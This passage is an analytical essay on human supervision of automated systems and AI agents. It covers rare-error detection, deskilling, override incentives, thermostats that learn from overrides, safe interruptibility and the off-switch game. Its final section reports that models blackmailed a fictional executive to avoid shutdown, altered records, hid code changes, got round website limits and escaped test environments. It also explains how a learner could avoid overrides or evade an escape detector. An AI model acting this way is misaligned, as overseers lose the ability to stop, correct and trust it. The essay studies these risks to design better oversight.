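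The problem may also be smaller outside the laboratory, because in many experiments people learn after every image whether they were right. This feedback made the threshold shift considerably larger. When targets are rare, the feedback usually confirms that the person was right to see nothing, so they come to expect nothing. Without feedback, people in some tasks shift the other way and count more borderline cases as targets.

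Someone supervising an AI agent gets feedback somewhere between the two. Nobody marks each approval as right or wrong, but the user usually sees nothing bad happen, which is a kind of feedback. It is less accurate than the feedback in the laboratory, where a searcher learns of a miss at once. A user who approves a harmful command may see the same thing on the screen as after a harmless one.

### Planting errors on purpose

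If people miss errors because errors are rare, a designer can add fake ones. Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag and then notify the screener that it was a test. Anthropic's altered permission prompt was a single test of the same kind, although it was meant to measure the testers, not train them.

Laboratory experiments give this idea limited support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a project that tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one improved the detection of rare targets. It alternated short bursts, in which targets were common and people got feedback, with longer periods with rare targets and no feedback. It also increased false alarms, as expected if the bursts lower people's threshold for reporting a target without improving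 their sensitivity. That would be a move from the second row of the table back towards the first.

More false alarms may be acceptable at an airport, where staff can resolve one in a few minutes by opening a bag. But using those minutes in other ways might catch as many threats. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (cases known to contain a target) did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which each case is read twice.

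Occasional tests may also be too rare to change what people expect. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's prompts is dangerous and the designer makes one in 50 a test. About 2% of prompts would then deserve refusal, which is within the range where most of the experiments found that people miss targets. Raising the share to 10% would mean faking about one prompt in ten, and few developers would put up with that. A burst of ten fake prompts at the start of the day would be easier to tolerate and closer to what worked in the experiments. It is unclear how long the effect would last in ordinary work, because the bursts in the experiments came close together.

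Bainbridge's warning about trust also applies to these tests. A user who has just been tricked into approving a fake deletion might reasonably wonder which of the other prompts were real, even if the machine announces the test immediately and nothing has failed. Users should know in advance that tests will occur.

Two other remedies act on motives and expectations. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. Caruso and colleagues describe a mock mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer, reversing the usual effect. An employer who used such feedback would have to mislead staff about their performance, and the feedback would presumably stop working once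 they found out.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor who is watching closely and expects trouble still has to recognise it and know what to do. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator brings a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets the output swinging around the target. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

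Knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running the process manually, and that later generations of operators would never understand it as well. Software companies may face the same problem with developers who have always worked with coding agents.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 that marks suspected growths on the screen. The date of an examination determined whether the system was on,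 so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they weren't still learning the job.

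The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it, but the drop remained after adjustment for both. But Budzyń and colleagues did not know why 37% of the patients had come for the examination, and patients with different complaints have different chances of having an adenoma.

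Workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that busier or more tired doctors might find less. The increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first examinations after AI was introduced.

The results with the AI switched on give further reason for doubt. According to Healthcare in Europe (2025), doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. Either the system was much less useful in these centres than in the trials, or detection had fallen both with and without AI. A change in the patients or the workload would explain such a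 fall, as would a loss of skill if doctors had come to search less carefully whether or not the system was on.

The fall did not clearly extend to advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most. Doctors found 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, but they found so few that the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of them got better and three got worse. The odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high after the AI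 as before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so a drop of that size is unlikely in these doctors.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians were measured after the AI was permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after removal. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance when they had AI assistance. A doctor who has learned to wait for a box on the screen may search less actively the next day, when no box will appear, but search actively again after a few weeks without AI. That would be a problem of attention more than of lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues could test this by comparing each doctor's first 20 examinations after the removal with the later ones.

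AI may even help beginners. The seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using it, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The lasting gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

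### Practice without the machine

In response to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off, and that their performance be checked separately with and without it. They add that losing some of a skill can be acceptable, because a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might pay more attention to exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. In their view, the loss becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

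The Polish study is evidence against the simplest version of this remedy. After the introduction of AI, doctors performed 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If AI caused the drop, it did so even though the doctors were working unaided almost half the time, far more than any practice schedule would require. If something else caused the drop, the study is no reason to schedule practice. Switching the machine off may therefore not be enough by itself. The practice might also need a goal and feedback, such as a second doctor reviewing the recording and pointing out what the first one missed.

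In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. They suggest that techniques that make people think before accepting a machine's advice might also help. They add that earlier trials may have made AI look more useful than it was, if the doctors in them also used AI on other patients and got worse at working without it. In the Polish centres, AI appears to add 2.9 points when compared with unaided work in the same months, but to subtract 3.1 when compared with unaided work before AI was introduced.

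They also cite *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. Flying fits Bainbridge's argument well, because manual control depends on timing and small, well-judged movements, the parts of a skill that Bainbridge thought deteriorate most without use.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where manual control would be too dangerous. A crude simulator is enough to teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, the night operators practised without permission, turning off the automatic control and running the process themselves when no manager was there.

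Developers who use coding agents could do the equivalent by fixing some faults without the agent, or by predicting what a command will do before reading the agent's explanation. Both exercises are sensible and easy to arrange, but the case for them rests on an analogy with industrial plants and aircraft. Skill at writing code only partly overlaps with skill at spotting a dangerous command, so a company that wants better supervisors should have them practise reviewing as well as programming. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience of taking over.

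### Effort and blame

A person who has correctly recognised a bad action may still decide that stopping it isn't worth the trouble. Let q be the chance, in the supervisor's judgement, that the action is bad. Let H be the cost to the supervisor if a bad action goes ahead, c the effort of overriding, and B the cost of having stopped a sound action, including the delay and any blame. Overriding is worthwhile for the supervisor if

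qH > c + (1 − q)B, or q > (c + B) / (H + B).

With invented values of H = 100, c = 1 and B = 9, the supervisor should override if q, the chance of a bad action, is above 9%. If the employer reprimands people for unnecessary stops and B rises to 49, the threshold rises to 34%. It is almost the same if B stays at 9 but H falls to 20 because most of the harm would fall on somebody else. Blame therefore raises the threshold, and when bad actions are rare, q is seldom high enough to justify the risk of a reprimand.

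Few people do this calculation, but it suggests where a designer can help. Making the button easier to reach lowers c, but c was already small in the example. Letting the supervisor pause an action and resume it a minute later makes a mistaken stop much less harmful. If B falls to 1, the supervisor should act on a suspicion of only 2%. An employer could do something similar by promising not to penalise anyone for a stop made in good faith.

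An override that expires by itself also limits the harm from a mistake, as it would when building operators forget that they left fans in manual mode. With an AI agent, however, an expiring stop could be dangerous. If a developer pauses an agent that is deleting files and goes to ask a colleague about it, the agent shouldn't start again after 30 minutes. It would be safer for the agent's permission to act without approval to expire instead. Auto-approve could switch itself off at the end of a task, so that a developer who turned it on for harmless work wouldn't still have it on when the agent next touched a live system.

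### Too little time

According to Bainbridge, plant operators who ran a process by hand used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called to an automated process by an alarm has had no such preparation, and has very little information to go on if they must act quickly. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and otherwise a response that depends on how fast the failure develops. If people have several minutes, they can work out what is happening. If they have less, well-practised emergency responses can give them more time. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and if no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

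Coding agents take an action every few seconds, so a user who is watching the screen can rarely stop a particular one. Making the action reversible gives the user more time. Suppose people who will eventually notice a wrong deletion take ten minutes on average, and that a person who hasn't noticed yet is equally likely to do so in any minute. If the deletion becomes permanent after five seconds, the chance of noticing in time is

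1 − e^(−5/600) ≈ 0.8%.

If the system keeps deleted files for 30 minutes, the chance is 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%. In the formula for override capacity, t rises from almost 0 to nearly 1, although the user is no more alert. This remedy doesn't work for actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email or publishing a password, but the system can delay those actions.

The chance to correct an answer also helps people undo reflexive errors. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* describes an experiment in which searchers who had pressed "absent" many times in a row could change their answer after pressing the key. This eliminated the extra misses of rare targets, but later studies found that it made little difference in difficult searches. An undo button probably helps a user who clicks "approve" and immediately regrets it, but not one who never saw the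 danger.

A designer can also ask for fewer and larger decisions. This saves time, and it makes bad cases less rare. Suppose each of an agent's actions has a 0.2% chance of being bad, independently of the others. A user who approves them one at a time should refuse one in 500. If the user instead reviews a plan containing 50 actions,

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

of the plans contain something bad. That is frequent enough to make looking worthwhile, and it may be part of the reason that users of Claude Code reject plans so much more often than prompts. But the user now has to find one bad step among 50, and the agent may depart from the plan or describe the step too vaguely for anyone to recognise the danger. Larger decisions are most likely to help when the plan puts its irreversible steps first.

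### Errors that people feel and errors they have to find

Most of these problems don't apply when people override a thermostat because of ordinary discomfort. They don't have to monitor the temperature, because being too hot gets their attention while they are doing something else. Rarity probably matters little too, since someone who has been comfortable for a month doesn't need stronger evidence to conclude that the room is stuffy. People also don't lose the ability to feel too warm, though someone who rarely uses the thermostat may forget how to set it to hold a temperature. The remaining obstacles are the effort of getting up or finding the app and, in a shared office, the fear of annoying colleagues.

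Override rates from homes therefore indicate how much discomfort people will tolerate before they act, but they are almost no help in predicting how well people would find an error they can't feel. Radiologists looking for tumours and operators watching control panels are a better comparison for that, and they miss a lot even when they are trained and trying hard.

People can supervise both thermostats and AI agents well on the errors they feel and badly on the rest. A developer notices at once when an agent is slow or builds the wrong page, and most interruptions of Claude Code seem to be about problems of this kind. But a household has to look for the error if a thermostat's setpoint drifts by an amount nobody notices, or if heat builds up in a room where someone is asleep.

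Designers can make some errors easier for people to notice. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, but pointed out that they often hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. For example, when a home air conditioner slowly loses refrigerant, the thermostat keeps the room at 74°F by running the machine for longer. The resident feels nothing wrong until the hottest afternoon of the year, when the machine runs without stopping and the room still gets warmer. A thermostat that reported the longer running times in May would give the resident time to have the air conditioner repaired.

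## What does a controller learn from being overridden?

An override can change how a controller behaves afterwards. Suppose a household lowers the setpoint from 77°F to 75°F on three evenings in a row. On the fourth evening, a simple thermostat returns to 77°F, but one that learns from manual changes starts at 75°F. The household overrides the learning thermostat less because it has less to correct. However, a controller can also reduce overrides without making people better off, and an AI agent has many more ways to do this than a thermostat does.

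### Thermostats that learn from manual changes

Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 point whenever the room is within 2°F of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off more or less at random. After a lot of trial and error, it heats the room only when the room is cold.

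That reward measures temperature, not comfort, so some researchers have tried training controllers on people's corrections instead. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort* turned the thermostat changes of simulated people into rewards, and found that a controller could learn from these rewards alone. In *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning*, Elehwany, Ouf and colleagues trained a thermostat on unprompted overrides by simulated occupants. It quickly learned the preferences of every type of occupant they tried, but the energy savings depended on those preferences and on how erratically the occupants used the thermostat.

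A designer can also charge the program a fixed penalty for displeasing someone. *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human* (2021) does this with a cost that the program tries to keep low. In one of its two modes, presumably when someone is in the building, the cost at each step is

0.00001u² + 200 (if the room is outside 20 to 30°C) + 100 (if the occupant signals discomfort),

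where u is how hard the equipment works. Researchers mostly choose such numbers by trial and error. Here an unhappy occupant costs half as much as a room outside the permitted range, and the penalty is the same for mild discomfort as for misery.

Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response*, followed overrides over the course of training. They simulated ten Quebec homes in winter, with a separate program controlling each heat pump. The reward depends on the gap between the room temperature and the setpoint:

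| Room temperature | Reward |
|---|---|
| More than 2°C below the setpoint | Minus the gap, raised to a power between 1 and 2 |
| Up to 2°C below | 0 |
| Up to 2°C above | Minus the gap |
| More than 2°C above | Minus the gap, raised to a power between 1 and 2 |

With a power of 2 and a setpoint of 21°C, the program scores 0 when the room is at 20°C and −9 when it is at 18°C. The program can therefore save energy by keeping the room slightly cool.

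Kaspar and colleagues considered a separate penalty for each override but left it out, partly because it might have made the heating swing up and down more. Overrides still affect the reward by moving the setpoint. Suppose the room is at 18.4°C and the setpoint is 20°C. The gap is 1.6°C and the reward is 0. If the resident raises the setpoint by half a degree, the gap grows to 2.1°C and the reward falls to −4.4. The program can avoid this drop by keeping the room a little warmer beforehand.

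The simulated residents were based on an earlier study of real thermostat records, *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024). For a typical household in the morning or evening, the study's formula gives a 2% chance that someone will turn up the heating within the next hour when the room is at 21°C, rising to 15% at 19°C and 57% at 17°C. In a household that prefers cooler rooms, the chance at 19°C is only 3%.

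Over ten rounds of training on two past winters, overrides became fewer and smaller, but not rare. In the winter that Kaspar and colleagues kept back for testing, the ten homes made 692 overrides in 90 days, or about 0.77 per home per day, compared with the one every two days described as normal in the earlier study. Demand response events made up about 4% of the hours but included 21% of the overrides. The share of events that residents overrode can't be calculated from these figures, because some events had more than one override. One home made 33 overrides in 25 events.

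The program could also learn the wrong thing from an override. In one home the temperature fell below 16°C, and the simulated resident raised the setpoint in steps to 22°C. The house took hours to reach 22°C. By then the override had expired and the setpoint was back just below 20°C, so the program lost reward for overheating the house, even though the resident had requested the higher temperature.

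Learning controllers have had some success with real people. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested a learning controller for lighting, called LightLearn, in their own offices. The university says a controller that adapts to each room can save about 21% more energy without making occupants less comfortable. People who have built a controller are probably more patient with it than other office workers would be.

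Real overrides are also a noisier signal than simulated ones. To build their formula, Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker kept only homes where people were noticeably more likely to turn up the heating when the room was cold. Only 119 of 701 homes qualified, probably in part because overrides are so infrequent that any correlation with temperature will tend to look weak, but some people were surely acting out of habit or because they were about to go out. A missing override is also ambiguous, because a thermostat that treats it as approval will count any temperature as comfortable while nobody is home.

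### Three ways to get fewer overrides

A controller that loses reward for each override can improve its score by serving people better, as its designer intended, but also by making changes that people don't notice or by making overriding harder.

One way to reduce overrides is to serve people better. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* uses more than 151,000 interactions with ecobee thermostats to predict what would happen if each household got a setpoint change suited to its habits instead of the same change as everyone else. Companies have deliberately chosen two other ways: Renew Home aims for changes people don't notice, and Xcel has locked thermostats. A program that learns from overrides could end up doing either without anyone deciding that it should.

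In this example with invented values, the program's score for an event is the energy it saves minus 10 times the chance of an override.

| What the program does | Energy saved | Chance of an override | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every home the same change | 3.0 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Suits the change to each household | 2.5 | 8% | 1.7 |
| Changes the temperature too slowly to notice | 2.6 | 3% | 2.3 |
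| Responds to the override button only after a long delay | 3.0 | 5% | 2.5 |

Delaying the button is the worst behaviour, but it gets the best score because people give up on a button that doesn't seem to work. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because doubling it to 20 widens the gap. Delaying the button then scores 2.0, while adapting the change to each household scores 0.9.

The simulated homes couldn't have revealed this problem because their programs controlled only the heat pump and their residents reacted only to the temperature, so the only way to prevent overrides was to keep the room at a better temperature. The simplest safeguard for a real thermostat is likewise to let the learning program control only the heating and cooling, and have separate software that it can't affect handle the override. A company could guard against unnoticed changes by asking a random sample of residents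 whether they are comfortable, and rewarding the program for their answers as well as for the absence of overrides.

This separation is harder to achieve with an AI agent, because an agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to access the software meant to stop it.

### Interruptions that should teach nothing

People sometimes override a machine for reasons unrelated to how well it is doing its job. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, ignoring the time each trip takes, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator wanted to keep the robot out of the rain but unintentionally discouraged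 the more important task. A robot might similarly learn to avoid the person who can shut it down, or to disable the shutdown button.

Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on a detail of the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every step, they move the relevant entry towards a new estimate:

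Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action the robot actually takes)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that stepping outside earns 0, carrying a box earns 1 and a forced return earns 0. Q-learning gives stepping outside a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in any weather, because it uses the value of the best next action, which is still to carry a box. Sarsa gets 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, an average of 0.45 if half the days are wet. If sorting is worth 0.6, a robot using Q-learning keeps going out, while one using Sarsa switches to sorting.

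Orseau and Armstrong make a small change to Sarsa and call the result Safe-Sarsa. When a person interrupts the robot, Safe-Sarsa ignores the forced action when learning and uses one the robot would have chosen itself. They also prove that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, can be safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. This counters the worry that any sufficiently intelligent learner must come to resist interruption.

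The proofs require the button to fail sometimes, because if people could always interrupt the robot in some situation, it might never try enough actions there to learn the best one. In one version, a button press takes effect with probability 1 − c/√n, where n is how often the robot has been in that situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. In the formula for override capacity, e is therefore below 1 during learning, when the robot is most likely to make mistakes. A designer would presumably train such a robot where a failed button does no harm.

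The result also depends on whether the designer penalises overrides. The reward appears in both formulas, so if the designer deducts 100 points for each override, Q-learning will learn to avoid overrides just as Sarsa does. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether every learning method can be made safe so easily. They give the example of policy search, in which a program adjusts its behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values. The thermostat in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort* learned with a method of this kind, and many language models are trained with one too.

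The larger limitation is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the operator has already given the robot the right reward. When someone stops an AI agent from deleting a folder, it is usually because the agent has misunderstood what they want, and an agent that learned nothing from this would try again. A resident who turns down a thermostat also wants it to learn from the change. The ideal machine would learn about the task from an override without learning to prevent overrides, but a button press alone doesn't specify which lesson is intended.

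### Compensating an agent for shutdown

The AI safety research institute MIRI (2016) presented safe interruptibility as a new approach to corrigibility. An older approach, utility indifference, changes the agent's goal but not how it learns. Soares and colleagues wanted to give an agent a goal that would make it allow people to switch it off but otherwise behave normally. They built on Armstrong's proposal to compensate an agent for whatever it loses when people interrupt it.

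Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it finishes its work and 0 if someone shuts it down. It gains 10 points by disabling the shutdown button. If the designer adds 10 points to the shutdown outcome, the agent gets the same score either way and has no reason to interfere with the button.

An agent that gets 10 points whether or not the button works also has no reason to give up even a tenth of a point to repair the button, tell its programmers that the button is broken or build one into a new system. Soares and colleagues' own definition of corrigibility requires all three. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best result of this approach as an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

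Compensation can also give the agent a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and the compensation equals the average value of the projects that nobody stops. If people press the button at random, the agent's expected score is 5. If the agent can provoke them into pressing it whenever a project is about to fail, the projects that nobody stops are all worth 10. The compensation for the stopped projects is then also 10, so the agent's expected score doubles even though its work is no better.

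*(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, a research notebook, notes that Soares and colleagues found their approaches insufficient to solve the problem. It quotes them describing the shutdown button as a toy model for understanding bad incentives, not a design for a real agent.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to give a robot a positive reason to accept being switched off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to press the off switch. If the person presses the switch only when the action would be harmful, then waiting prevents the robot's harmful actions without blocking any others.

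In this example, an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The weak supervisor stops 13.6% of bad actions, the same share that Anthropic's testers stopped, and wrongly stops 3% of good ones, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject. These rates come from different people and are only illustrative.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
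|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Waits for a perfect supervisor | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Waits for the weak supervisor | 0.6 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 10 | about 2.4 |

Waiting for a perfect supervisor is worth 4 more to the robot than acting at once, but waiting for the weak one is worth only 0.36 more, which is 91% less. If the delay also reduces the value of waiting by 0.5, the robot does better to bypass the weak supervisor. If the supervisor tires and catches only 5% of bad actions, the advantage of waiting is just 0.02, even when the delay does no harm.

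The robot has even less reason to defer when bad actions are rare, as they usually are in practice. If only 1% of actions are bad, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting for the weak supervisor is worth about 9.5, because the supervisor loses more value by wrongly stopping good actions than they save by stopping the few bad ones. Waiting would be worthwhile only if a bad action did about 22 times as much harm as a good action did good.

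Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to the person, π(U) is the chance that the person lets an action of that value go ahead, and E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no such reason, and will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a robot that is too certain, and knows that the person is irrational, as having less incentive to allow the shutdown.

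Sometimes that is the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that mistook a competent adult for a toddler would make the same calculation and deny the adult the switch too.

A designer can't fix this just by making the robot less sure of itself. In the simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but beyond a certain point it also made the robot less useful, because the robot could no longer tell which actions were worth proposing. Usefulness fell further when the robot had more actions to choose from, so an agent with full use of a computer may be a particularly hard case.

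### Objections to the model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from whether the person switches it off. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the off switch, find out what the person wants and then decide for itself whether to act.

A related objection is the problem of fully updated deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites it, along with a paper by Carey on how systems of this kind can fail to be corrigible. The robot defers to people only because it is uncertain, and it will become less uncertain as it watches them. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it learns nothing more from another press of the button and has no more reason to defer. This does no harm if it has learned the right thing. But if its designers made a mistake in how it interprets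 people, so that it takes silence for approval, more observation will make it more confident in a wrong conclusion, and it will stop deferring when people most need to correct it.

The simple game also assumes that the person knows the value of the action, which is rarely true of someone supervising a coding agent. Suppose the robot knows that an action is worth +10, while the person can see only that actions of this type are worth −1 on average. A perfectly rational person will stop it, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0 and acting at once is worth 10. The robot is right in this case, but the person can't tell it from a robot that is equally confident and wrong. If the robot could show the person its evidence, it would have much less reason to bypass them.

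The most basic objection to this model is that developers don't give today's AI agents an explicit estimate of human welfare with calibrated uncertainty around it, so the model can't predict how often a real agent will accept correction. It is still useful as a warning about one kind of design. If an agent defers only because it calculates that its supervisor's judgement is useful, then tired supervisors weaken both the human check and the agent's reason to defer. Developers can avoid this by training the agent to accept a stop from its legitimate overseers without first judging how well they supervise. The agent will then sometimes obey a mistaken stop, but this usually does little harm if people can restart the work.

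### How current AI systems respond to restrictions

Developers' own documents from 2025 and 2026 describe systems that mostly stay within their limits but sometimes treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the task. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on bad goals of their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

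The most alarming reactions to shutdown have come from simulations. In one, set in a fictional company, a Claude model threatened to reveal an executive's affair after reading emails suggesting it would be shut down, The Jerusalem Post reports. Models from other developers behaved similarly. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and says the behaviour is completely gone from its newer models.

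That is good news about those tests, but developers can train a model to pass a well-known test without removing the tendency behind it. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog makes the more cautious claim of substantial progress. It also describes new simulations in which models acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, for example to protect another model. Some altered records or hid a code change, which would make it harder for a supervisor to notice a problem.

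Incidents outside simulations look different. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models had stayed focused on their assigned task and weren't pursuing independent goals. One model stopped by itself. The next month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named two underlying problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

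Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less serious cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have and got around limits on data access. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

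A model might regularly work around a website's limits but never resist a person who tells it to stop. Still, an agent has the same reason to do both, since any obstacle to its task lowers its chance of success. Training that rewards finished tasks, and rarely rewards stopping to report that a task can't be finished within the rules, would encourage a model to work around such obstacles.

The published rates of such behaviour use different denominators, so we can't easily say how common it is. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) in tests by the UK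 AI Security Institute, a government body, and that those actions affected real people and organisations.

The two figures needn't conflict. The institute had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with its usual security safeguards switched off and internet access switched on, which is far from ordinary use. A run also contains many completions. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, a run of 1,000 would have a 9.5% chance of including at least one.

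Anthropic has since added an automated check for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should make the tests safer. But if a developer also trained a model on the results of such tests, a blocked task would presumably receive no reward, and the model could get more reward either by staying inside the environment or by escaping in ways the check doesn't detect. The number of blocked attempts would fall in both cases.
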